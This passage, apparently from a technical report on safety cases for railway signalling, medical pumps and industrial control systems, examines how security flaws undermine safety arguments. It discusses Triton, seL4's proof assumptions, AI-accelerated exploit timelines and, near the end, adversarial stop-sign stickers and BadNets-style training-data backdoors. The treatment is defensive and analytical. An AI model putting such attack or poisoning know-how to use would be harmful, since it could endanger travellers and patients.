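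Schlehuber, Heinrich and colleagues, in *Challenges and Approaches in Securing Safety-Relevant Railway Signalling*, explain how the shell helps a railway apply security patches. A change that could affect safety-relevant parts needs fresh approval from the national safety authority, which typically takes several months. With a shell, engineers can patch the security part once they have shown that its interface to the safety part is unchanged and that it still meets agreed performance figures, such as availability. Those figures belong in the safety approval, because the safety part cannot do its job unless the security part meets them.

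Schlehuber and colleagues also suggest that the location of an outage would help identify its cause, since a failure in the security component would most likely be a security incident. That is a reasonable first guess, but the CrowdStrike outage began in a security product and involved no attacker.

A shell fails if there is a way round it. In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee through the mobile phone network while a journalist was driving it on a motorway near St Louis. They disabled the transmission, and later, away from traffic, the brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The failed assumption was that the entertainment computer could not command the parts that move the car. It was connected to both of the car's networks, which is a general weakness in car networks that microkerneldude describes. A diagram of two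 separate networks would have looked reassuring, so a reviewer should ask for a list of every device that connects to both.

### Deutsche Bahn's interlockings

An interlocking is a system that prevents conflicting train movements, such as two trains entering the same stretch of track. Deutsche Bahn's interlocking computers are in buildings. The object controllers, which turn the computers' commands into signals for the points and lamps, are in boxes along the track. According to *A Security Architecture for Railway Signalling*, the existing reference design encrypted traffic between the operating centre and the interlocking, but not traffic from the interlocking to the trackside.

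The new design divides the network into zones, each with a security level of 2 or 3. The designers found no guidance in IEC 62443-3-3 on how to secure the conduits between zones, so they worked out two kinds of protection themselves. Between zones of the same level, a "security box" beside each object controller encrypts the traffic and does basic filtering. Between zones of different levels, such as the interlocking and the maintenance system, a gateway inspects each message and passes only those of an approved type. The gateway can also cut off a zone completely.

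All this equipment reports to a staffed security centre. If staff discover a new kind of attack, they can change the filtering rules immediately and install a patch later, after testing it in a simulated environment. This is the main practical benefit of keeping security out of the safety program, but the separation also lets someone under pressure change what reaches the signals without a safety assessment. At worst, a bad rule should block legitimate commands and stop trains, provided that the safety program rejects anything dangerous the rule lets through.

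Encryption ends at the security box, so the last stretch of cable to the object controller is unprotected. The designers acknowledge this small gap and want to make it as short as possible, for example by putting the box and the controller on one circuit board. Opening the housing sets off an alarm, but the alarm does not stop an intruder, and the nearest technician may be an hour away.

The design also assumes that an untargeted attack, such as an ordinary computer virus, cannot put the signalling in an unsafe state, because such attacks "typically" do not get past the safety measures. But "typically" only supports the claim that this is unlikely, not that it is impossible. According to the paper, no comprehensive countermeasure exists for denial of service, so the design relies on redundancy, with at least two channels for every signalling message. This works well against a cut cable, but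 an attacker who can flood one channel may be able to flood the others.

### Two channels and a voter

Braband and Schäbe's second pattern is for software that has to run on the same computer as the safety program, such as a virus checker that needs daily updates. The system has two channels, each with a copy of the same safety program. Channel N is sealed except when engineers install a new version of the safety program. Channel P also contains the virus checker and other software, which engineers can patch at any time. A set of points can move only if both channels agree, which a simple device called a voter checks.

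An intruder who takes over P cannot move the points, because N will refuse. N cannot act alone either. The voter can also check that the safety programs are still identical by sending both channels a question and comparing the answers. This would reveal accidental changes, but malicious software on P might give the expected answer.

The design does what it promises against one kind of attack. It does less against others:

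| Situation, with a train standing on the points | N | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder controls P and wants to move the points | Refuses | Agrees | The points stay still |
| A message triggers a flaw in both copies of the safety program | Agrees | Agrees | The points move under the train |
| Train detection wrongly reports that the track is empty | Agrees | Agrees | The points move under the train |

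In the second row, the voter receives two matching answers and accepts them. Freezing the safety program makes this worse, because a flaw that attackers know about stays in both channels until the next approved version. The two channels could run different programs written by separate teams, but that would mean approving two programs, and as Rushby noted, such programs do not fail independently. In the third row, the programs are correct but the input is wrong. Separate sensors for each channel would help if one attacker could not deceive both. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that they left out the inputs, power supply, communication and separation between the channels, and that there is still "some homework to do".

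An intruder in P can also make the system less safe without directly causing a dangerous decision, just by agreeing with everything N decides. Suppose each channel independently makes a dangerous decision once in 1,000 times. The safety case would claim that both do so together about once in a million times. But if P always agrees with N, all of N's mistakes go through, and the system makes dangerous decisions about 1,000 times as often as claimed. If attackers might control P, the safety case can therefore take credit only for N.

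An attacker who only wants to stop the railway has an easier job. They only have to make P withhold its agreement when the track is clear and a train is waiting. A faulty patch would have the same effect. Braband and Schäbe mention a larger version with two sealed and two patchable channels, in which three of the four must agree, so the railway could keep running without one patchable channel. But both patchable channels run the same security software, so an intruder who gets into one can probably get into the other. That would stop the railway, because the two sealed channels are not a majority.

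### Triton and the check that caught it

Redundant channels were tested in practice at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in 2017. Such plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of controllers that is separate from the normal control system and shuts the plant down if, for example, the pressure rises too high. This plant's safety controllers came from Schneider Electric's Triconex range, which uses triple redundancy.

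According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), intruders moved through the office and plant networks to the safety system and installed malware, now called Triton, that gave them complete remote control of it. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that they reached it through an engineering workstation, the computer that engineers use to program the controllers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that they meant to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared to run normally.

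The plant instead shut itself down twice. StJohn-Green's *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe* attributes the discovery to the controllers' triple-redundancy checks, which the attackers had apparently triggered by mistake. The FBI blames bugs in the malware. These explanations are compatible, since the bugs caused an anomaly that the checks detected.

This is a doubtful success for redundancy, because the checks detected an inconsistency that an attacker might have avoided by altering every copy in the same way. The redundant processors all took their programs from the same place, so anyone who controlled it could tamper with all of them. Braband and Schäbe's sealed channel would have been harder to alter, but it also needs a way to receive new versions of the safety program, and that route would need the same protection.

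It was wrong to assume that the safety system would still be trustworthy if someone had taken over normal control. In a report on Triton quoted by SecurityWeek, an American government cybersecurity centre warned that degrading both systems at once could cause physical harm.

Much of the FBI's advice restores the missing separation by physical means. The safety network should be isolated, and engineering workstations should never connect to any other network. Other systems that need data from the safety controllers should receive it through a gateway that physically allows only outbound traffic. The controllers have a key switch with a "program" position, and operators should see an alarm whenever the key is in that position. The alarm lets operators check at a glance whether the assumption that nobody can reprogram the controllers still holds.

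The separation also has to be maintained after the incident. The intruders later regained access to a file server to find out how the plant had responded. Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in a version released in June 2018, but nearly four years later the FBI warned that older controllers were still in use.

### Cryptography inside the frozen part

Sometimes engineers cannot separate safety and security completely, because the safety program uses cryptography. In Braband and Schäbe's third, mixed pattern, this cryptography stays in the frozen part, and a second security component outside it receives all the patches. The outer component has to make up for whatever the inner cryptography lacks. It may eventually encrypt the messages well enough to make the inner encryption unnecessary, and engineers can then remove or replace the inner encryption at the next safety update.

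Their example is ETCS, the European train-control system, in which a message authentication code is meant to prove who sent a permission to proceed. The original code is 64 bits long and uses a cipher whose core dates from the 1970s. In 2017, researchers from the University of Birmingham and elsewhere showed that someone who recorded enough radio traffic could forge a permission that a train would accept. They estimated the chance of success at about 1% after weeks of monitoring an entire national network. The attack would be difficult, but a forged permission could cause a collision.

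The assumption that broke was that the code had enough margin to last as long as the trains. Braband and Schäbe ask for algorithms with some reserve, including one that nobody can break "within the next months". Months are a short time for equipment that runs for decades. The mixed pattern is reasonable only if the outer component really exists and really gets its patches, so the safety case should treat the inner code as sufficient only until a stated date. (How cryptography ages in service is a matter for the next stage of the work.)

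### Putting both programs on one processor

The patterns so far mostly use separate hardware, which costs money, takes up space in trackside cabinets and leaves gaps like the one behind Deutsche Bahn's security box. Partitioning avoids these problems by letting programs share hardware while technical controls restrict them to permitted channels. The program that enforces these restrictions is usually a separation kernel, a small operating system core that gives each partition its own memory and share of processor time.

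*Security Requirements Engineering in Safety-Critical Railway Signalling Networks* (Heinrich, Vateva-Gurova and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach in a later design for railway signalling, which runs safety-critical and other applications on one device. *Implementing a Security Architecture for Safety-Critical Railway Infrastructure* (2021) reports an implementation for an object controller, including a test bed. Heinrich (2021) describes the change as moving the separation from the physical world into a virtual environment. This removes the unprotected cable, but it also removes a boundary that an inspector could see, and both sides now depend on the same processor, power supply and kernel.

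The kernel therefore must meet a high standard. *certMILS eases security certification of railway systems*, in Global Railway Review, lists four properties that such a platform needs: programs cannot bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, it checks every interaction, and it is small enough for people to evaluate. An ordinary operating system is too large to evaluate in this way. According to computer scientist Gernot Heiser's blog, microkerneldude, software typically has one to five faults per 1,000 lines, or perhaps 0.3 if the engineering is unusually good. Networking software of 100,000 lines would then contain 30 to 500 faults. Heiser concludes that designers should assume an attacker will take over such software and isolate it from anything critical.

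Heiser recommends seL4, a kernel that he helped to develop. A computer-checked mathematical proof shows that its code does exactly what its specification says. According to the seL4 Foundation, this rules out whole classes of common programming errors. Further proofs show that the kernel enforces boundaries between programs. On some processors the proof extends to the binary code, so users do not have to trust the compiler that produced it. For a safety case, a proof that no program can write to another's memory is much stronger evidence than testing, but it holds only under a list of conditions.

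### What the seL4 proof assumes

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* publishes that list, which makes the kernel unusually easy to argue about. Several of the conditions could matter in a signalling cabinet or a pump:

- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code, on ARM processors, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel have put it into the right initial state.
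- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, as many network cards do, are absent or behave properly.

At Heiser's rates, roughly 1,540 unproved lines of ordinary code would contain between zero and eight faults. That is only a rough guide, since people have reviewed these lines far more carefully than most software. The last condition probably deserves more attention, because a faulty or hostile device with direct access to memory could overwrite the kernel, and the theorem would no longer describe the running code. The Foundation says the proof carries over to the whole system only if the drivers for such devices are formally verified too.

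A kernel enforces only the boundaries that engineers specify, so it will correctly let the virus checker access the safety program's memory if someone has granted that access. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the verification of a version for several processor cores as work in progress. A company that runs the safety program on one core and the security software on another therefore cannot rely on the proof for a single core. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), the proof that secrets do not leak uses a scheduler that gives each group of programs fixed turns. A safety case that relies on seL4 should name the version, the processor and the configuration, and explain how the product meets each condition of the proofs.

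The largest omission is time. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the verification does not model time, so it cannot rule out information leaking through how long operations take. For the same reason, the proof alone cannot show that the safety program will always meet its deadline. A safety case needs separate evidence for that, and for a brake command, meeting the deadline may be more urgent than preventing leaks.

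### How shared processors leak

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If two partitions share the cache, one program's activity can push out the other's data. The second program's memory then becomes slower to read, and from that delay it can infer what the first has been doing, even though neither has broken any rule about memory. *Time Protection* (Ge, 2018) reports that existing operating systems could not prevent such leaks, and describes a remedy built for seL4.

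The remedy gives each partition its own section of the larger cache. When the processor switches from one partition to another, the kernel clears the smaller caches and then waits until a fixed time has passed, so that nothing can be learned from how long the switch takes. This is not quite enough if the partitions communicate. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes two programs that share some memory, where messages may pass from the first to the second but not back. The first program can tell whether the second has used the shared memory by timing its own access, so information leaks back to the first. To prevent this, the kernel has to selectively clear the part of the cache used for the shared memory.

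Some leaks come from the processor's design. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in most modern processors that could let a program discover data belonging to other programs or to the operating system. The assumption that the hardware kept each program's data separate had been false since the affected computers were made, and every product with the same kind of processor shared the problem.

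How much a leak matters for safety depends on the information. An intruder who learns the position of a set of points can't move them with that information alone. But if the safety program holds the key for signing commands, an intruder in the next partition who obtains it can send commands that look genuine. So partitioning that keeps a faulty program away from the brakes may still not keep a key secret. The simplest precaution is to store keys on separate hardware, but this adds back one of the boxes that partitioning was supposed to eliminate. The 2021 railway implementation included a separate security chip, a Trusted Platform Module.

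### When stopping is what the attacker wants

All these designs stop when something goes wrong. If an attacker floods the network, as Schlehuber and colleagues describe, the security component goes down and the safety part enters its fail-safe state until the security component recovers. A signal that loses contact with the interlocking shows "stop". This rule works well for random faults, because they are rare and a stopped train cannot run into anything. But an attacker who cannot defeat the safety functions can still choose when to trigger them.

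Braband noted in 2017 that most reported attacks on railways had interrupted services without causing dangerous incidents. In August 2023, attackers in Poland used false emergency radio signals to stop or delay nearly 100 trains over one weekend (Radio Poland, *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland*, 2023). The following Tuesday, false signals halted another 25 passenger trains in four regions (TVN24, *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*). Police had by then arrested two men, one of them a serving police officer (*Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*).

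The railway operator said that passengers had been in no danger and that the signal was not part of rail traffic control. The operator was drawing the usual boundary between safety and availability, and may well have been right that weekend. But the assumption that anyone who sent the signal would have seen a real emergency was wrong. Adding a login would be a poor solution, because someone who sees a car on the track has no time to log in. Since a missed warning may kill people and a false one usually causes a delay, it makes more sense to let the train stop first, verify the sender afterwards and give controllers a quick way to cancel a false alarm.

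Attackers can do this without a computer or a radio. In September 2026, suspected sabotage at around 30 locations caused signalling failures across much of the Netherlands, according to CNA's *Dutch rail network crippled by suspected sabotage* (2026). Darroch (2026), in *Third suspect arrested over nationwide railway sabotage campaign*, explains that the saboteurs had interfered with the equipment that detects trains, and that services stopped across the country. Better encryption would not have helped, because the security shell protects messages about whether the track is clear, and the interference happened before any message was created.

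The failure of a single shared service can also stop every system that depends on it without an attack. On the evening of 23 June 2026, the radio system that German railways use for internal communication failed nationwide. SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026) reports that all trains stopped and that engineers fixed the problem in about 90 minutes. There was no evidence of an attack, but the outage showed potential attackers that disabling this one service is enough to stop Germany's trains.

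A fail-safe state is only safe for a time, and only under certain conditions. A train can wait in open country on a mild night for a couple of hours. In a hot tunnel, a crowded train may become dangerous much sooner, especially if passengers decide to walk. A chemical plant is generally safer after an emergency shutdown than with its pressure rising, but it may need power for cooling, and engineers tend to regard restarting as riskier than steady running. For some of the pump's patients, the fail-safe state may be safe for only a few minutes. A reviewer can use the same outage durations that help to expose hidden dependencies, and ask what happens if the system stays in its fail-safe state for 10 minutes, 2 hours or 5 days. The reviewer can also ask whether other organisations' systems would be in their fail-safe states at the same time.

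StJohn-Green observes that safety engineers want a system to fail safe and security engineers want it to fail secure. These goals coincide when a railway's filter fails and blocks every message, because the trains stop. They conflict in the pump, so its makers let it keep running within the last valid dose limits. A railway that loses radio contact might similarly let trains with valid permissions continue to the next station, if the interlocking can guarantee that their route will stay clear.

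The railway also cannot stay stopped forever, which gives an attacker another opportunity. Schlehuber and colleagues note that every interlocking function has a fall-back for when it fails, and that the fall-back is normally less safe, such as staff checking by telephone that a section is empty. Suppose the fall-back is 100 times as risky per hour as normal operation. If it is used for one hour in 10,000, it adds about 1% to the total risk, which is reasonable to accept in a safety case. If an attacker forces the railway to use it for one week in a year, that year's risk nearly triples, even though every safety function has worked as intended. The figure of one hour in 10,000 would come from records of faults, which don't account for attacks, so the safety case has to show that the fall-back is tolerable for as long as an attacker could keep it in use.

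## Keeping the safety case true after release

A safety approval applies to a fixed version of a system. Suppose an assessor accepts the claim that the infusion pump takes new dose limits only from the hospital pharmacy. The next day, a researcher publishes a flaw in the software library that checks the pharmacy's signature. The flaw was already there when the assessor accepted the claim, but now anyone can read how to forge a dose limit. Nobody can rely on the claim any longer, even though the pump's code has not changed. In the 2013 outline case, this problem belongs under the claim that the pump will stay adequate.

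Railways have the same problem over a much longer period. Boss's *Signalling and Cyber Security* describes the traditional expectation that a signalling system will run undisturbed for decades after commissioning, with changes to the safety code only if the track layout or the operating rules change. By contrast, van Gulijk, Bearfield and Thomas, in *Security/Safety Assessment with the STAIRCASE Model*, expect that the software in a train's central computer may need monthly patches. Boss concludes that regular patching is economically incompatible with safety certification. But the system can't stay unchanged either, because chip makers stop producing old parts. Replacing a part can also trigger recertification.

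Designs that surround a frozen safety program with patchable security software avoid much of this conflict. But as Boss points out, the security software does nothing about a flaw in the safety program. Boss thinks it is probably reasonable to revalidate the safety case when such a flaw is found. The railway then needs another way to protect its trains during the months that revalidation takes.

### When someone publishes a vulnerability

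The pump's makers first have to find out whether the pump contains the faulty code. They need a software bill of materials, which lists every software component in the product and its version. They also need a computer to match that list against known vulnerabilities, because new ones are published too quickly to check by hand. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities gained 16,949 entries in October 2026, or nearly 550 a day.

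If there is a match, someone traces it upwards through the safety case. The library supports the signature check, the signature check supports the claim about dose limits, and that claim supports the claim that the pump never delivers a dangerous dose. The team treats all of these as failed for now. If it then finds a reason why the flaw does no harm, for example that no outsider can reach the pump network, it should record that reason beside the flaw, because a new network connection would make the flaw matter again.

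If the flaw does matter, the hospital can patch the pumps, isolate them or stop using them.

| Response | What the hospital does | What the safety team needs to know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Installs a corrected library | Whether the new version changes timing or anything else the safety program relies on |
| Isolate | Disconnects the pumps, which keep their last valid dose limits | How long patients can safely go without a change to those limits |
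| Stop | Takes the pumps out of service | Whether the ward has another way to deliver the drugs |

Isolating the pumps from the network is usually the fastest response to an attack that keeps them running, but only if someone has analysed the effects in advance. Otherwise, nurses might discover during the attack that a disconnected pump refuses every new prescription.

Testers need to check at least that the patch stops the attack and that everything else still works. They can check the first by trying the attack, but the second takes longer. The hospital might then install the patch on a few pumps before the rest, and leave a ward's spare pumps until last. This guards against a faulty update disabling every pump at once, as the CrowdStrike update did to computers, but it leaves the spare pumps open to attack for longer unless they stay disconnected until they are patched.

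Reapproval is quicker if the manufacturer and the regulator have agreed in advance which changes need a full review. In 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told device makers in guidance that changes made solely to strengthen cybersecurity generally do not need a new review. The manufacturer still has to confirm that the change does nothing else, and a patch to the signature library could easily slow the pump's response to a nurse.

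### How long attackers take

To choose between these responses, a hospital or railway needs to know how soon an attack might follow publication of a vulnerability. AI systems have become much better at finding vulnerabilities, but measurements for 2026 show a less dramatic change in the time to attack than demonstrations of those systems suggest.

Lbath and colleagues compared a decade of public records. The catalogue gained 89,749 vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Among vulnerabilities that the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median delay between publication and listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Much of the acceleration in attacks came earlier, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. The security company Mandiant found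 that the average time from patch to first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023.

These delays are rough estimates. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found a dated patch for only 15.7% of them. Most of the exploitation dates were the dates when a catalogue listed the vulnerability, and the attacks may have begun long before. A median delay of two to five days is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a grace period.

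*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces figures that look far more alarming, from a project called the Zero Day Clock. In these data, the median time from disclosure to exploit falls from 771 days for vulnerabilities published in 2018 to zero for those published in 2025 and 2026. At least part of this fall occurs because attackers have had less time to exploit the newer vulnerabilities. The 2018 median includes exploits that appeared years after disclosure, but a vulnerability published in 2026 cannot yet have a delay of 771 days. The 90-day limit that Lbath and colleagues used largely avoids this problem.

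The number of attacks has probably risen. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, or about 18 a month instead of 11. On the other hand, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large American technology firms that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding flaws, with Chinese firms that had no access. Relative to the Chinese firms, the American firms more than doubled their disclosures and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws, but could not observe whether customers had installed the fixes, which is the slow step for a hospital or a railway.

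In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 18 published security patches for the Firefox browser and asked it to work out how to attack unpatched copies. It produced eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour. It also produced eight for 21 flaws in the core of Windows, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. The Firefox tests used only the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, and a real attacker would also have to find victims and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues plausibly predict that industrial controllers and medical devices will become more exposed because they are patched slowly.

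At least one recent campaign resembled the demonstrations. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investment firm's newsletter, describes one operator who used a few hundred AI agents to exploit two flaws in a print-management program. The flaws had been public for four days. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries, and half of the victims were schools. An attack can even start before a flaw is made public. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose own AI agents found an unpatched flaw from a rough idea of what it involved.

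Defenders are much slower than this. Moody's found that flaws known to be exploited took a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). For railway equipment, reapproval alone can take several months. A safety case for such equipment should therefore claim that the operator can isolate it within hours and that people stay safe until the patch is ready, not that the operator will patch a serious flaw before anyone exploits it.

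AI has also changed which flaws people discover. Lbath and colleagues found that from July to October 2026, people reported 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws that were at least ten years old per month as in 2025. The count covers only software whose age is known, but railways and hospitals run a lot of old code. A long record without reported flaws is now weaker evidence than it used to be that the software has none.

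### Successive safety cases

None of these steps is possible if the people running the system cannot find or understand its safety case. In 2017 a train driver on the Cambrian line in Wales noticed that temporary speed limits were missing from the cab display. The limits gave people at seven level crossings enough warning of an approaching train. According to *Redefining rail systems verification and validation* (Bearfield, Van Gulijk and Thomas, 2022), investigators found that a restart the previous evening had cleared the limits from the signalling system's volatile memory. The database that should have reloaded them had also failed, yet the signallers' screen still showed the limits as in force.

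Nobody had attacked the system, but its safety case no longer described it accurately. The supplier had adapted code from a product in Spain, where track maintenance staff, rather than signallers, used the terminal. Much of the safety documentation came from another project, on which engineers had reconfigured the system to keep the limits in permanent memory. The Welsh system never received that change. So few design records survived that the supplier had to reverse-engineer its own product for the investigators.

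Bearfield and colleagues propose a sequence of safety cases called the STAIRCASE model. Van Gulijk and colleagues describe it with a fourth step, for operation and maintenance:

| Safety case | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Before the contract | Each bidder sets out the core safety argument, so that the buyer can compare designs while they are still easy to change |
| Preliminary | Early in the project | The project team and the future operator identify local differences and pass clear requirements to suppliers |
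| Validated | Before approval | The project gathers the evidence for the regulator |
| Operation and maintenance | In service | The operator sets out responsibilities, tasks, controls and remaining risks |

At each step, the organisation in charge checks new requirements and assumptions against those already set. A buyer reviewing an outline safety case for the Cambrian line might have asked who used the terminal in Spain and who would use it in Wales.

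Bearfield and colleagues think the model would have made the failure much less likely, but they were judging their own proposal against an accident whose causes they already knew, and they had not yet tried it on a real project. The model is also least developed for the operating stage, where this problem is worst. Van Gulijk and colleagues say only that fast-changing risks at that stage may require new procedures for cybersecurity or patching. A sensible addition would be to send each vulnerability back to the earliest step whose claims it affects. A flaw in one hospital's network settings would then go to the operator, while a flaw in the pump's basic design, which affects every customer, would go back to the manufacturer.

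### Giving each assumption an owner, a sign and an expiry date

Safety law normally expects whoever creates a risk to manage it. Bearfield, van Gulijk and colleagues (2023), in *Transformation of cyber security/safety assurance*, point out that this principle doesn't work when the risk comes from an attacker. Somebody else therefore has to own each assumption about attackers. The owner needs a way to notice when the assumption fails and the authority to act on it.

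BSI's idea of pairing assumptions with measurable indicators can be extended with a threshold and an agreed response. Two entries for the pump might look like this:

| | No outsider can reach the pump network | The pharmacy's signature cannot be forged |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Hospital network manager | Pump manufacturer's head of security |
| Sign to watch | Devices on the network that are not in the inventory | Published attacks on the signature method or its software |
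| Threshold | One | A practical forgery, or a margin that falls below an agreed limit |
| Response | Disconnect the device, then check recent dose limits | Isolate the pumps and replace the method |
| Expiry | 12 months, or any new connection | Five years, or the end of the supplier's support |

Checking more often can matter more than checking more carefully. Suppose contractors connect an unauthorised laptop twice a year and leave it until somebody notices. With a monthly inspection, each laptop stays for about 15 days on average, so the assumption that no unauthorised device is connected is false for 30 days a year, or 8% of the time. With an automatic scan every hour, and another hour to remove the laptop, it is false for about three hours a year, or 0.03% of the time. By Powell's reasoning about doubtful assumptions, this lowers the upper limit on the risk far more than any improvement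 to the pump's motor could. The calculation applies to careless contractors but not to attackers, who could connect just after a scan and finish before the next one.

A count of zero unknown devices may also mean that the scanner has failed. Like a railway's message filter, the scanner should be tested now and then, which someone can do by connecting a harmless device.

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, includes this kind of monitoring in the safety case. Its safety performance indicators attach a measurement and a threshold to a claim. If a carmaker claims that its vehicle leaves cyclists enough room, an indicator might count how often the vehicle passes within 1.5 metres of a cyclist. Too many close passes show that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The average passing distance would be a poor indicator, because it could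 stay high if the vehicle made a thousand wide passes and ten dangerous ones.

This approach works well for close passes because they happen often enough to count. A successful attack may happen only once, so five years without one is weak evidence that the next attempt would fail. Security indicators should therefore mostly measure the conditions an attacker needs, such as unknown devices, the number of days systems go unpatched, or accounts that still belong to former staff. Some intrusions also cause no visible fault. Boss mentions a real case in which someone used a SIM card from signalling equipment to make phone calls to Malaysia. The calls would have shown up on the phone bill but not in a count of signalling failures.

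An expiry date in a safety case should trigger a review and not automatically switch anything off. If a pump stopped accepting the pharmacy's signature at midnight because a certificate had run out, the expiry date would create a hazard. The owner needs a warning early enough to replace whatever is about to expire.

### Cryptography as an assumption that ages

The strength of cryptography is perhaps the clearest example of an assumption that can become false while the equipment stays the same. RSA, a widely used signature method, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into its two prime factors. Researchers test this difficulty in public by factoring ever larger numbers. The record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when two efforts using AI coding agents raised it to 862 and then 896 bits, as PostQuantum.com reported that month.

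Engineers can turn the record into a measure of how much margin is left. For a number N, the work that the best published method needs grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

Much older equipment uses 1,024-bit keys. Dividing the work for 1,024 bits by the work for the record gives the margin:

| Year | Public record | Work to break 1,024 bits, compared with the record |
|---|---|---|
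| 1999 | 512 bits | About 7 million times |
| 2009 | 768 bits | About 1,200 times |
| 2020 | 829 bits | About 200 times |
| September 2026 | 896 bits | About 30 times |

A designer who chose a 1,024-bit key in 1999 seemed to have an enormous security margin. Railway customers usually demand support for more than 25 years, so the equipment could still be in service with almost none of that margin left. Breaking a 2,048-bit key would still take about 35 billion times as much work as the present record.

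An expiry date predicted from past records would have been badly wrong, because the record rose by 61 bits in the decade after 2009 and by 67 bits in one month of 2026. The record also depends on whether anyone with enough computers tries to break it, and intelligence agencies do not publish their attempts. The public record therefore gives a minimum for what attackers can do.

For this reason, the threshold should leave enough time for replacement. A railway that had decided to replace its keys once the margin fell below 10,000 would have started by 2009, about 17 years before the margin reached 30. The formula also assumes that nobody finds a better method, and a large quantum computer would provide one. Newer schemes designed to resist quantum computers can also have weaknesses. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that an AI model had found an attack that significantly weakened one of them,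 the signature scheme HAWK. These are further reasons to build equipment with replaceable cryptography and to test the replacement procedure before anyone needs it.

### What the law now requires

Several laws now oblige manufacturers to do some of this work, or soon will.

| Law | Main duties of upkeep | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity | Monitor and respond to attacks and vulnerabilities, and report to the approval authority at least once a year | In the EU, new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 |
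| UN Regulation 156, on vehicle software updates | Assess and record whether each update affects safety or an approved system | Same as Regulation 155 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Deal with vulnerabilities during a declared support period, and warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting one | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
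| EU Machinery Regulation | Design safety controls to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts, and keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload | From 20 January 2027 |
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Plan how to monitor and fix vulnerabilities in connected medical devices, provide patches and list software components | For new applications since 29 March 2023 |

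These rules leave gaps. The American rule applies when a manufacturer asks the FDA to approve or clear a device, so it may not cover a pump already on the ward until the manufacturer makes a change that needs a new application. The Machinery Regulation mostly concerns design and does not by itself require years of patches. The Cyber Resilience Act does require them, but it excludes medical devices and most road vehicles, which have their own rules.

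The Act has no general exemption for railway equipment, but only the reporting duty applies to products sold before 11 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them. Most of the signalling now in service will therefore fall outside the duty to patch. *Certifying Ghosts* also questions how much the reporting duty helps, because if attackers exploit a flaw before anyone discloses it, the manufacturer's warning may come after the attack.

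For new equipment, the support period must normally last at least five years and reflect how long the product is likely to be in use. A signalling supplier would struggle to justify five years of support to a railway that expects to use the equipment for 25, but it may well offer less than 25. The railway should record the supplier's declared end-of-support date in the safety case as the expiry date of every claim that depends on the supplier's patches.

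## Safety cases for AI systems, where security is often an unstated premise

Patches and new keys repair exploitable software. A vehicle that has learned to recognise road signs from example images has another weakness, because an attacker can change what its camera sees without touching the software. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. An image classifier mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign in about 85% of the frames. The classifier was a research model, not part of a car on sale.

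No component had failed. The classifier did what its training had made it do, with an input that its tests hadn't included. Its makers might have shown that it misreads only one stop sign in 10,000, but that result supports a claim about its performance on the road only if the signs there resemble those in the test. Snow can also make signs look different from those in the test, but an attacker can choose to alter the sign at the most dangerous junction.

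Suppose the car also uses a map, which omits one stop sign in 1,000. If the two errors are independent, the car misses one stop sign in 10 million. With stickers on the sign, the camera is nearly certain to misread it and the car depends on the map alone, so it is about 10,000 times more likely to drive through. Other cars with the same classifier will probably make the same mistake at that junction.

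An attacker who can alter a classifier's training images can train it to make specific mistakes. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added mislabeled images of stop signs with a small sticker to a training set. The resulting classifier took most stop signs with that sticker for speed limits, but it read ordinary signs about as well as one trained on the original images, so a test on ordinary signs would not have revealed the fault.

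### What vehicle guidance asks for

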